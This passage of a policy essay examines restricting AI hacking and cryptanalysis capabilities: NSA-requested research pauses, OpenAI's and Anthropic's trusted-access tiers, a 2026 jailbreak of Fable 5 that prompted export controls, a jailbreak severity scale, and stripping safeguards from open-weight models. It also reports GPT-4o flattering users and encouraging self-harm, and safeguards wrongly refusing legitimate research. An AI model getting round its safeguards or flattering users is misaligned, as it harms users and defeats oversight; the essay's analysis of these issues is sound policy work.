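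The companies did not mention pausing research, but two unnamed sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all done so at the NSA's request, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The sources said the agency was also considering requiring security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, limiting commercial users' ability to find weaknesses with AI, and requiring that the NSA see any significant findings first. On 8 December the NSA said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). It did not say whether it had asked for a pause, as DiMolfetta noted in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (2026). It is also unclear what legal authority the agency would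 have to impose one, as Democracy Now! points out in *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026).

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, had already argued against slowing the research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts that researchers should be careful about when and how they disclose a discovery that threatens systems in use, because defenders may need time to respond. But she opposes slowing discovery itself, because people trust a cryptographic system when experts have tried for years to break it and failed, and because no one can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but many cryptographers without such an interest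 also believe in open testing.

Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser's argument in the same statement that announced their new safeguards. Those safeguards may also slow legitimate research. Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* extended its restrictions to new or improved ways of breaking widely used cryptography. Grubbs (2026), in *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, quotes the company's warning that this may block some harmless work, such as designing new cryptography and research in number theory. The rules apply to every customer, even those Anthropic has verified for other security work. Anthropic expects them to affect fewer than 0.006 per cent of sessions on its Opus models, or about one in 17,000, but those sessions will mostly belong to the few people who do this kind of mathematics. Grubbs, a cryptographer, had heard from colleagues that the models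 now refused their ordinary academic requests. He expects large companies to negotiate exceptions that small companies and independent researchers won't get.

The dispute shows how well a control point can work when only a few companies hold the best models. According to Reuters, the NSA got three competing companies to pause without a public order or a new law. The dispute also shows how little time such a pause may gain. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The security researcher Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and that foreign companies would do the work instead.

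Even a short delay could be valuable here, because replacing a form of encryption means changing an enormous number of systems, while a company can fix an ordinary software flaw with a patch. Anthropic and OpenAI, which knew about the problem before almost anyone else, don't expect to finish moving their own systems until the first half of 2027. It is easy to justify keeping the attack methods secret until more organisations have moved, but harder to justify blocking all customers from this kind of research, since engineers need to know which systems are weak and whether the replacements are sound. A block with exceptions for qualified cryptographers would give most of the same protection and hinder less of that work, if providers could decide fairly who qualifies.

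### If AI is outlawed, will only outlaws have it?

Soghoian's objection resembles a familiar argument against gun control, that criminals ignore bans and only law-abiding people give up their guns. Shooting News Weekly's *The Authoritarian Mind* applies this argument to AI, in response to a campaign to ban superintelligence and require licences for advanced AI development. It concedes that such laws might work briefly, because a large data centre, like an illegal gun factory, is hard to hide. But it argues that computing keeps getting cheaper, and that a ban could not be enforced once people could do the same research in a basement, much as 3D printers let people make guns at home. It recommends preparing for misuse and keeping AI away from power plants, dams and weapons.

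MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, answers that many countries have banned guns anyway and become much safer. He wants the United States to test open-weight models and ban those that fail. To use a banned model, people would have to download it from a site such as Hugging Face or run it on a cloud company's servers, and American law can be enforced against both. MacCarthy admits that American law can't easily be enforced against companies and servers abroad, so he also wants an agreement with China.

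The gun-rights argument is too strong even for guns. Japan has very strict gun laws and very few shootings. In 2022 a man there killed the former prime minister Shinzo Abe with a homemade gun, so the law did not stop a determined attacker. But he had to spend months making a crude weapon, which most people who might shoot someone in anger would never do. Gun bans can work because illegal guns are scarcer, more expensive and often worse.

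The argument is even weaker for closed models. Criminals get many of their guns by stealing them from lawful owners, but customers of a closed model don't have its weights, so criminals can't steal the weights from them. They would have to break into the developer's systems or get around the safeguards, and the developer can watch for both.

The argument is stronger for downloaded models than for guns. An illegal copy of a model works as well as a legal one and costs almost nothing to make, so one person who keeps a banned file can supply everyone else. MacCarthy is right that removing a banned model from popular sites would put off casual users, but he is too confident that attackers would need those sites. They could pass the file to each other directly or get it from a foreign host. They would still need powerful hardware to run the largest models, and this is the one part of the problem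 that resembles an ordinary weapon.

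## Can a provider tell which users to trust?

The provider of a closed model can refuse service to anyone, but it has to know whom to refuse. A penetration tester, whom companies pay to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, makes much the same requests as a criminal. For closed models, the fourth premise of the argument for restriction therefore depends on how well the provider can tell legitimate users from malicious ones without meeting them.

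Toh and Jain credit Toby Shevlane with introducing the general approach, "structured access", in 2022. Everyone reaches the model through an interface the developer controls, so the developer can set different rules for different people.

Under the access schemes of 2026, what a model will do for a user depends on what the provider knows about them. Someone who signs up with an email address gets the default safeguards. Someone who also shows a passport may get fewer refusals. An organisation that proves it does professional security work may get a model that will attack a computer system on request. The provider keeps records of what these users do and can withdraw their access. Permission usually covers only one field. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, for example, verified security professionals still face the ordinary safeguards on biology.

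### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI began its scheme in February 2026, when its newest programming model, GPT-5.3-Codex, was also its best at hacking. The company wrote in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that restrictions meant to prevent harm had hindered honest security work, and that it wanted to ease them for defenders whose identity it had checked. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors looked for signs of hacking and sent high-risk requests to a weaker model. OpenAI expected the monitors to catch some legitimate work too, and let affected users regain the stronger model by verifying their identity.

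In April, OpenAI widened the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also gave some vetted users GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its main model trained to refuse fewer security requests. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the company wrote that it did not think it practical or appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. It wanted to base access on objective criteria, mainly proof of identity, and hoped to automate the decisions over time.

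OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) uses two requests to illustrate the three levels of access that existed by May. When a user asked for a program that exploits a published flaw, the ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer ways to check for the problem. With trusted access, the same model wrote the program but would not run it against a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber did both. OpenAI said this version was not meant to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, only more permissive. The levels therefore controlled which requests the model would fulfill, and someone who got past the ordinary model's safeguards could have gained access to much of the same capability.

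OpenAI now calls the scheme Daybreak and divides it into two tiers, Blue and Red. Adults with a paid account can apply for Blue, which reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and some earlier models. Only Red reduces refusals on the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Individuals can't apply for Red, though a few have it as an exception. The most specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires another approval on top of Red.

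### Fable, Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic started with a much smaller group. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company gave Claude Mythos Preview to 12 launch partners in April 2026 under Project Glasswing. All were American technology or financial firms whose systems mattered to critical infrastructure, and about 40 more American software companies followed. Anthropic wanted them to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. Foreign governments and businesses also wanted to protect their systems, so Anthropic later proposed giving access to 111 more organisations, many of them overseas, and the US government approved the list.

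Everyone else had to wait for Fable 5, the version with safeguards. Anthropic trains its classifiers to sort requests about hacking into four classes:

- **Prohibited use** helps attackers far more than defenders, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power station.
- **High-risk dual use** includes penetration testing and writing programs that exploit flaws.
- **Low-risk dual use** includes scanning public systems and finding flaws that other available models could also find.
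- **Benign use** includes repairing known flaws and studying records of an attack.

Fable's classifiers are supposed to block the prohibited and high-risk classes. They also block a large part of the low-risk class as a "safety margin". Anthropic considers high-risk work legitimate or harmful depending on who is doing it and with whose permission, so checking users could help most with this class.

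In August, Anthropic began offering some of Mythos's results without access to the model itself. Its *Claude Security* product uses Mythos 5 to scan a business customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The customer can't give Mythos other instructions. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic argues that this is much safer than direct access. That is probably right, because the customer can't ask for a working attack. But attackers can also use a list of unrepaired flaws, and anyone can get a copy of an open-source program to scan. The product is meant for code that customers own, but ownership may be hard to verify.

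Since October, people outside Glasswing have also been able to apply for direct access to newer Mythos models through the Cyber Verification Program, which has three tiers. Individuals can apply only for Defense Access, which covers work such as investigating attacks and confirming that flaws are real. Red Team Access lets organisations practise attacks on systems they have permission to test, with up to 75 approved users. Specialized Access allows up to 25 people in an organisation to test systems such as power grids and bank transfers, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government.

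Applicants for the higher tiers must prove their profession. A small testing firm without recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and show evidence of recent work. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team Access applications in two weeks. It can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its rules.

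The table compares the two schemes as they stood in late 2026.

| | OpenAI's Daybreak | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|
| What individuals can get | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models | Fewer refusals of defensive work on recent models, including Mythos 5.2 |
| What only organisations can apply for | Fewer refusals on the newest models, and specialised hacking models | Help with authorised attacks, including on critical infrastructure |
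| How individuals prove identity | Government ID and other checks | Government ID, sometimes with a live selfie |
| What the provider keeps | Records of use by default, with exemptions handled separately | Records of use, unless the organisation has an exemption |
| Who can't join | Free users, under-18s and people in some regions | Free users |

An independent researcher can therefore get more from Anthropic's strongest models than from OpenAI's. Both companies reserve help with attacks mainly for organisations, which usually have more to lose than an individual and more people who might notice misuse.

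### Why the schemes don't try to predict who is dangerous

A provider might prefer to test applicants for dangerousness directly. Suppose that 1 applicant in a million is dangerous, and that a test catches 99 per cent of dangerous people and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. Let b be the share of applicants who are dangerous, c the share of them whom the test catches, and f the share of harmless people it flags. The chance that a flagged person is dangerous is

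bc / (bc + (1 − b)f).

If one applicant in a million were dangerous, the test would have a 99 per cent chance of flagging that person, but it would also flag about 10,000 harmless people. Only about 1 in 10,000 of the people flagged would be dangerous. If all of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users took the test, it would flag about 12 million harmless people and fewer than 1,200 dangerous ones.

The test would still reduce the risk per user by a factor of about 100, since only about 1 in 99 million of those who passed would be dangerous. Whether that is worth 10,000 wrong refusals depends on how much a refusal harms the person refused. Losing access to a specialised hacking model is an inconvenience for most people, while losing all access to AI, or having the police visit, would be much worse.

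The result also depends on who applies. Attackers have a reason to want fewer safeguards, so they may be more common among applicants than among the public. If 1 applicant in 1,000 were dangerous, about 1 in 11 of the people flagged would be dangerous. Further tests could help, but if 1 applicant in a million were dangerous, someone who failed three independent tests of this quality would still have only an even chance of being dangerous. Real tests are rarely independent, because someone with an unusual background may fail all of them for the same reason.

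The larger problem is that nobody has a test this good. So few people have tried to commit mass murder with a virus or shut down a power grid that researchers have little evidence about what distinguishes them beforehand. A test based on anger, isolation or strange political beliefs would flag many harmless people.

Providers instead check facts that leave records, such as a person's name, employer and permission to test a system, so they don't have to guess at anyone's character. These checks deter attackers who don't want to be identified. They also make bans harder to evade, because a new email address isn't enough to open another account, and they give police a name to start from after an attack. OpenAI also looks at signs such as the state of an applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

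### What the checks miss

A thief who takes over a verified account gets its privileges without passing any check. To prevent this, OpenAI has required individual members since 1 October to sign in with a physical security key, which is much harder to steal over the internet than a password. Anthropic requires organisations to replace the digital keys their programs use at least every seven days. These measures make theft harder, but an intruder who controls a computer where the owner is already signed in might still use the account.

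Insiders are harder to stop, because their identity and job are real. Bruce Ivins, the suspect in the anthrax letters, would have passed most checks of this kind. Anthropic requires organisations in its higher tiers to confirm that they run background checks, and the limits on approved users reduce the number of people who could misuse their access. Beyond that, the main protection is monitoring, but a dishonest tester's requests may look like ordinary work, and trusted access relaxes the safeguards that would have blocked them.

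Background checks also can't catch first offenders, who have no record to find. A foreign intelligence service could easily create the record it needs by registering a company and employing two certified testers.

Companies and governments may also disagree about the same applicant. After the US government had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations, the company added about 50 more. One was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. The firm named in some news reports denies any link to China. According to *The Washington Post*, the affair damaged the government's trust in Anthropic, and the National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

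### The export order of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a source close to the company as saying that it had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way to word requests that got past some of the model's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else, and they asked him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's.

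Several other companies contacted officials. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites reports that concerns about unauthorised Chinese access also contributed to the government's decision.

Accounts of 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the company received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with no details of the threat. Soon after 5 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on both models by letter, requiring Anthropic to get government approval before letting anyone abroad, or any foreign national anywhere, use them.

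American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. It later explained that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. By 10 p.m. everyone had lost access, including Americans the order allowed to use the models.

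Techzine suggested that Anthropic could have kept the models available to Americans by checking identity, but was either unable or unwilling to do so. Checking the identities of hundreds of millions of people in one evening would have been very hard, and many common identity documents, including most American driving licences, don't establish citizenship. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* to consider what controls they would need to check users' nationality in future.

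Nationality would have been a poor test of who was dangerous, even with perfect identity checks. More than 95 per cent of the world's people are not American, and hardly any of them are hackers, so the rule would have mainly excluded harmless users, such as a hospital in Canada. It would also have let American criminals keep their access.

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks were deadlocked by the following Tuesday. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

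By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also promised government officials earlier access to test its most capable models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement a "fragile truce".

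### How serious was the bypass?

The technique got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic reported that less capable models, including one from a Chinese company, found the same flaws, and that every model it tested, even its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If these results are right, the bypass gave attackers practically no capability they couldn't get from other models.

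The company had an interest in this conclusion, but outside experts also doubted that the bypass was serious. Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic asked to review Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kinds of questions defenders normally ask. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘Fix this code’* that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the order. They wrote that Anthropic's models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely so, and that withdrawing them hurt defenders.

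The public evidence suggests that this bypass did not justify a worldwide shutdown. Officials saw Mythos as the first model powerful enough to threaten national security, and a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. This criticism has some merit, because a small breach can indicate larger weaknesses in the same safeguards. But the letter contained no specific details of the danger, and Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the hacking abilities that set Mythos apart. Anthropic also says that researchers from the government's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

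Part of the trouble was that nobody had an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). It scores a jailbreak on four questions:

1. How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
2. For how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work?
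3. How little effort does it take to turn it into a working attack?
4. How easily could an attacker learn the technique?

The total gives a provisional level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. If the first answer is that attackers gain nothing, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 regardless of the other answers. The June bypass would probably have received that rating, based on Anthropic's account of its tests.

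Anthropic gives the example of a model that someone tricks into finding Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. This would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, but it would score zero now because every scanner detects it. The scale is sensible for judging one jailbreak, but it has the same weakness as other measures of marginal risk, because each company can rate its own jailbreaks as minor if its competitors' models offer the same help.

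The dispute over the government's powers continued after the shutdown ended. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", because it relied on powers that Congress had not designed for publicly accessible AI services. An official told Axios that future models at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration. One person familiar with the matter called this a "de-facto licensing regime". Unlike the American licences for dangerous pathogens, it had no published conditions that a company could meet in advance. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants the process to be transparent and set out in law.

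### Privacy, exclusion and wrong refusals

Monitoring affects far more people than the few whom providers want to catch. Anthropic says it deletes nearly all the traffic it keeps from Fable and Mythos after 30 days, and logs every time an employee looks at it. The consultancy Forrester, in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, warned that safety monitoring had come close to making customers' data potentially visible to governments. Stored conversations could also attract thieves, because those from a security team may describe unrepaired flaws. OpenAI is trying to limit this exposure with a system that looks for patterns of misuse without showing staff what customers wrote.

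Independent researchers lose the most from the preference for organisations. They have found many important flaws, but they may have no employer to vouch for them. Both schemes let them into the lowest tier, which covers much defensive work. However, they can't easily get help with a realistic test attack, even when the system's owner has given permission.

People in poorer countries face further obstacles. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region, and an individual needs a paid plan and a physical security key, which cost much more relative to income in Malawi than in California. Project Glasswing's first partners were all American. A hospital in a country without access uses the same software and faces the same attackers as everyone else. Anthropic has committed $35 million in credits to help secure open-source software, which should benefit users everywhere, but the hospital has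 to install the fixes.

Wrong refusals are more damaging when applicants can't contest them. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, an applicant described passing the identity check, being turned down, and then hearing from support staff that they had no way to find out what was wrong. One complaint doesn't show how common this is, but according to OpenAI's guidance, support staff cannot overturn a decision or give details of the checks behind it. The company has also removed some individuals' access because of its own technical error and asked them to apply again. Keeping the checks secret makes them harder to cheat, but a provider could have a person review disputed cases and still keep most of that benefit.

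The misuse that these schemes prevent is much harder to measure, and neither company's description of its scheme includes an estimate. Anthropic reports that outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, one that would unlock a wide range of harmful help, and did not find one. But Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely. It aims to make them slow and expensive enough to find that it can catch the people using them.

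That should stop most unskilled attackers from getting the strongest help. Professional criminals and governments can steal accounts, set up companies or pay someone to look for a jailbreak, so the fourth premise is weaker for them. They also need AI less, though it can still help them attack faster and more often. The case for checking users is strongest for capabilities that few honest people need, such as planning an attack on a power grid. It is much weaker for the ability to find ordinary software flaws, because a strict check would turn away many defenders and an attacker could use another model.

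## Can a model be restricted once anyone can download it?

A provider can check users, watch for misuse and ban people only while it controls the model. For open-weight models, the fourth premise of the argument for restriction therefore depends on what happens before release and whether any safeguards still work afterwards.

### What ends with release

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two models that OpenAI released in 2025. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the old one. In August, it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were soon downloading more than 3 million times a month. If that model had had a similar fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected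 version, but it couldn't have made anyone switch to it.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the leading open models at about a terabyte, which takes a little over two hours to download on a gigabit connection. A site such as Hugging Face can delete its copy of a dangerous model, but nobody has a list of everyone else who has one. Even if every copy were gone, Barnett doubts that a government could prove it to its rivals.

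Developers also can't monitor how a downloaded model is used, and licence terms are hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used in Chinese military work, which Meta's licence forbade.

Training away a model's refusals costs far less than training a model from scratch. Özcan and colleagues add that users sometimes weaken a model's safeguards by accident while adapting it to their own work.

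Altered models are easy to find. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) reports about 7,000 on Hugging Face from which people had deliberately removed the safeguards. They were well under 1 per cent of the more than 2 million public models the site hosted that year (Gomes, 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*). Their small share does little to limit access, because one person can remove the safeguards and everyone else can download the result. Most people who use such models probably have no violent purpose. But the Internet Watch Foundation, which tracks child sexual abuse material, has found that offenders prefer open models for generating it because they can work offline, where they are unlikely to be detected.

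Gomes cites an experiment in which a little extra training weakened the safeguards of not only a downloadable model but also a closed one. This was possible with the closed model because its provider let customers train their own versions. The provider could respond by inspecting the training data or withdrawing that service, but the developer of the downloadable model could do neither.

### Safeguards built into the weights

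Some researchers are trying to make models that stay safe after people alter them. Most attempts adjust a model that has already learned something dangerous, and Casper thinks these have gone badly. Even the best usually fail after a few dozen or a couple of hundred steps of hostile training, each a small adjustment of the weights.

Filtering the training data works better, because the model never learns the dangerous material. Casper and researchers from EleutherAI, AISI and Oxford removed documents related to biological hazards, trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the rest, and then tried to teach them the missing knowledge. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on biological text, roughly ten times more than with earlier methods, and their unrelated abilities did not noticeably suffer. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for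 training, but it also removed many harmless documents.

This is the most promising result so far, but it has several limits:

- **The protection wears off.** Someone with the missing documents and enough computing power can still put the knowledge back, and then publish the altered model for people who have neither.
- **A model can read what it never learned.** The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it with a question, for example from a search engine.
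- **It doesn't always work.** Casper and colleagues cite a test on gpt-oss in which filtering was ineffective. They suspect that the details of the method matter a lot, but developers seldom report how much data they removed.
- **Larger models may need more filtering.** Nobody knows how much a very capable model could work out from harmless documents that remain.

Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. Casper and colleagues conclude that it can remove knowledge of a whole scientific field fairly durably, but not a general tendency, such as willingness to answer harmful requests. It is unclear whether filtering would work against hacking, which depends on more general skills. It may be most useful in biology, where a successful attack could be worst and relatively few people need the knowledge that would be removed.

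Those few people would still lose something, but modular training might let a developer serve them as well. A model normally spreads what it learns across its weights, but in modular training the developer steers knowledge of a chosen subject into a separate set of weights. The developer can delete that set before publishing the rest, and could keep the complete model for vetted users.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues tested a version of this in 2025 by removing biology from a small model trained on English Wikipedia. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did after a standard method of erasing it from a finished model. That figure can't be compared directly with the tenfold one for filtering, because the two experiments used different tests. Their approach worked better than filtering when some documents were mislabeled. Amodei has since described newer research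 on modular training by Anthropic and the company AE Studio as promising. But removing encyclopedia biology from a small model is much easier than removing a dangerous skill from one with a trillion weights.

### How much time does a closed model buy?

Even if every developer of a closed model kept dangerous users out, an open-weight model would reach the same level of ability before long. The lag varies widely from model to model. By Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind the closed models when its weights came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Amazon Ergo was 175 days behind on 1 December 2026. The lag also grows until the next open-weight release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its developer published the weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December.

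Epoch AI, a research group, used a different index and found that open models lagged by an average of four months in the first part of 2026. These general measures may understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, even unintentionally.

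AISI's summer estimate of the lag in hacking ability was four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Its latest tests suggest the lag has broadly held since. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well at attacking three simulated computer networks. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June and the Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi's weights in November, so the lag in this case was about five months.

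In June, the US government considered Mythos 5 dangerous enough to bar every foreigner from using it. By November, anyone in the world could download a model that performed comparably on these tests. The tests used simulated networks, and neither model completed the hardest one, so the two may not be equally dangerous in a real attack. Still, the results show that a restriction on one company's model can lose much of its effect within months.

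Older abilities can also help attackers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment with the open-weight model GLM-5.3. Mozilla publishes some repairs to its Firefox browser before users receive the update, and GLM-5.3 turned such repairs into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Open models can be cheap to run. A long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with two of Anthropic's models, compared with an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for $85.

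Suppose the checks on a new closed model prevent ten successful attacks a month, and an equally capable open model appears after six months. By then, the checks will have prevented 60 attacks. After that, most attackers can switch to the open model, and the checks are useful only for abilities it still lacks. If each new generation of closed models adds dangerous abilities, the checks will keep preventing some attacks, but for each generation only until open models catch up.

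Hardware delays access a little longer, because the largest open models don't run on home computers. In 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the best models. On those figures, a dangerous ability might reach people who can rent several powerful chips after about half a year, and people with a gaming computer about half a year after that.

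For the best open models, then, the fourth premise holds for months rather than years.

### The dispute of July 2026

Moonshot AI unveiled an earlier model, Kimi K3, on 17 July 2026 and said it would publish the weights by 27 July. Three days after the launch, it stopped taking new subscriptions because it lacked the computing capacity. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) suggests that this shortage makes it sensible to give a model away. If other companies run Kimi on their own machines, far more people can use it than Moonshot could serve itself.

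Moonshot said K3 rivalled the best American models. But according to Aspen Digital, British and American government testers found it significantly weaker at hacking than the newest leading models, though stronger than GLM-5.2. By Raschka's general measure, K3 was 95 days behind.

On 20 July, Axios reported that the launch had revived Trump administration efforts to limit the use of Chinese models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describes options including limits on government purchasing, security warnings, and adding Chinese laboratories to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would require Americans to have a licence to use their technology. *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Uko, 2026) notes that an outright ban would be nearly impossible to enforce because people can download the weights. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models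 reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, quotes Chinese experts who expected a ban to expose weaknesses in American AI without stopping China's progress.

Four days later, 25 companies and organisations published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Microsoft and Nvidia led it, and the first signatories included Meta, IBM, Palantir and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, although both sell mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. Anthropic did not sign. On the Monday, Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 25 companies to promote open models as a defence against attacks.

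Shepard (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that the letter did not mention China or Moonshot. Microsoft and the other signatories cited familiar benefits of open weights, such as privacy and independence from a single supplier, and conceded that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". But they argued that closed models are risky too, because criminals can break into them and the models can fail in ways outsiders can't see. They wanted the government to give researchers and new companies more computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

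Axios observed that a company's business model helps predict its position. Nvidia, for example, sells more chips when more people run models. OpenAI's signature doesn't fit this pattern. The signatories also conceded a point about control in the letter, so they were not simply denying the danger.

Some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. In a reply that Anthropic published within days, Amodei denied ever advocating one and described open-weight models without dangerous abilities as a public good. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop the terrorists and criminals he worries about, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. It would also not address his larger fear, that an authoritarian government will use powerful AI for conquest or repression, because such a government could train its most dangerous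 model in secret and never publish it.

This is a strong argument against banning business use. A ban might still protect companies from hidden flaws in a foreign model, but that is a different aim from keeping the model away from attackers.

Amodei proposed three other measures. He said the United States should stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, act against large-scale copying of American models, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

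### Testing before release

Testing matters more for open models than for closed ones, because a developer can't withdraw an open model if someone later discovers a dangerous ability. It is also more demanding, because testers should try to remove the safeguards and then measure what the altered model can do. Casper says few developers have adopted such tests and researchers don't yet agree on the best ones. Even after a model passes, people may make it more dangerous by training it on new material.

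David Sacks, an investor and formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, objected to Amodei's approach in August. He called the agency it would require a "DMV for AI", after the offices that issue driving licences in many American states and are notorious for their queues. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks expected models to wait in long queues for approval while China, without such rules, moved ahead. Sacks also accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning it wanted rules only a large company could easily follow. Amodei answered that his company tries to design proposals that burden the leading developers and exempt smaller ones.

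Kahn defends regulation by pointing out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. The comparison helps show that regulation can coexist with competition, but it is less helpful on timing. An inspector can close a bad restaurant after it opens, so the city doesn't have to be right in advance. Regulators can restrict an open-weight model effectively only before its release, which makes both a delay and a mistake more serious.

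Sacks's objection is strongest when a test applies in only one country. On 3 December, the best American open-weight model was about three months behind the best Chinese one. If American developers had to wait two months for approval, they would fall further behind, and the most capable open model in the world would still be released untested. The US government can assess foreign models after they come out. CAISI, its testing centre, assessed GLM-5.2 and judged that it was probably the best open-weight model at hacking at the time of its release. This can warn defenders, but attackers may already have the model by then.

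The objection is weaker for tests that finish quickly and cover only the most capable models. A developer can let testers in while it is still training a model, so approval need not add months. Some defenders of open models also accept testing. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) supports making outside evaluation and a documented release decision mandatory if necessary. It opposes restrictions unless there is good evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. Its claim that the best models gave attackers a negligible advantage is much harder to defend for hacking after the results of 2026.

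The remaining disagreement is mainly about what should happen to a model that fails a test. If the test only produces a report, the developer still decides whether to release the model. A power to block publication would stop some dangerous releases, but it would also invite the kind of free-speech lawsuits that earlier controls on software faced.

### Other ways to limit what people can download

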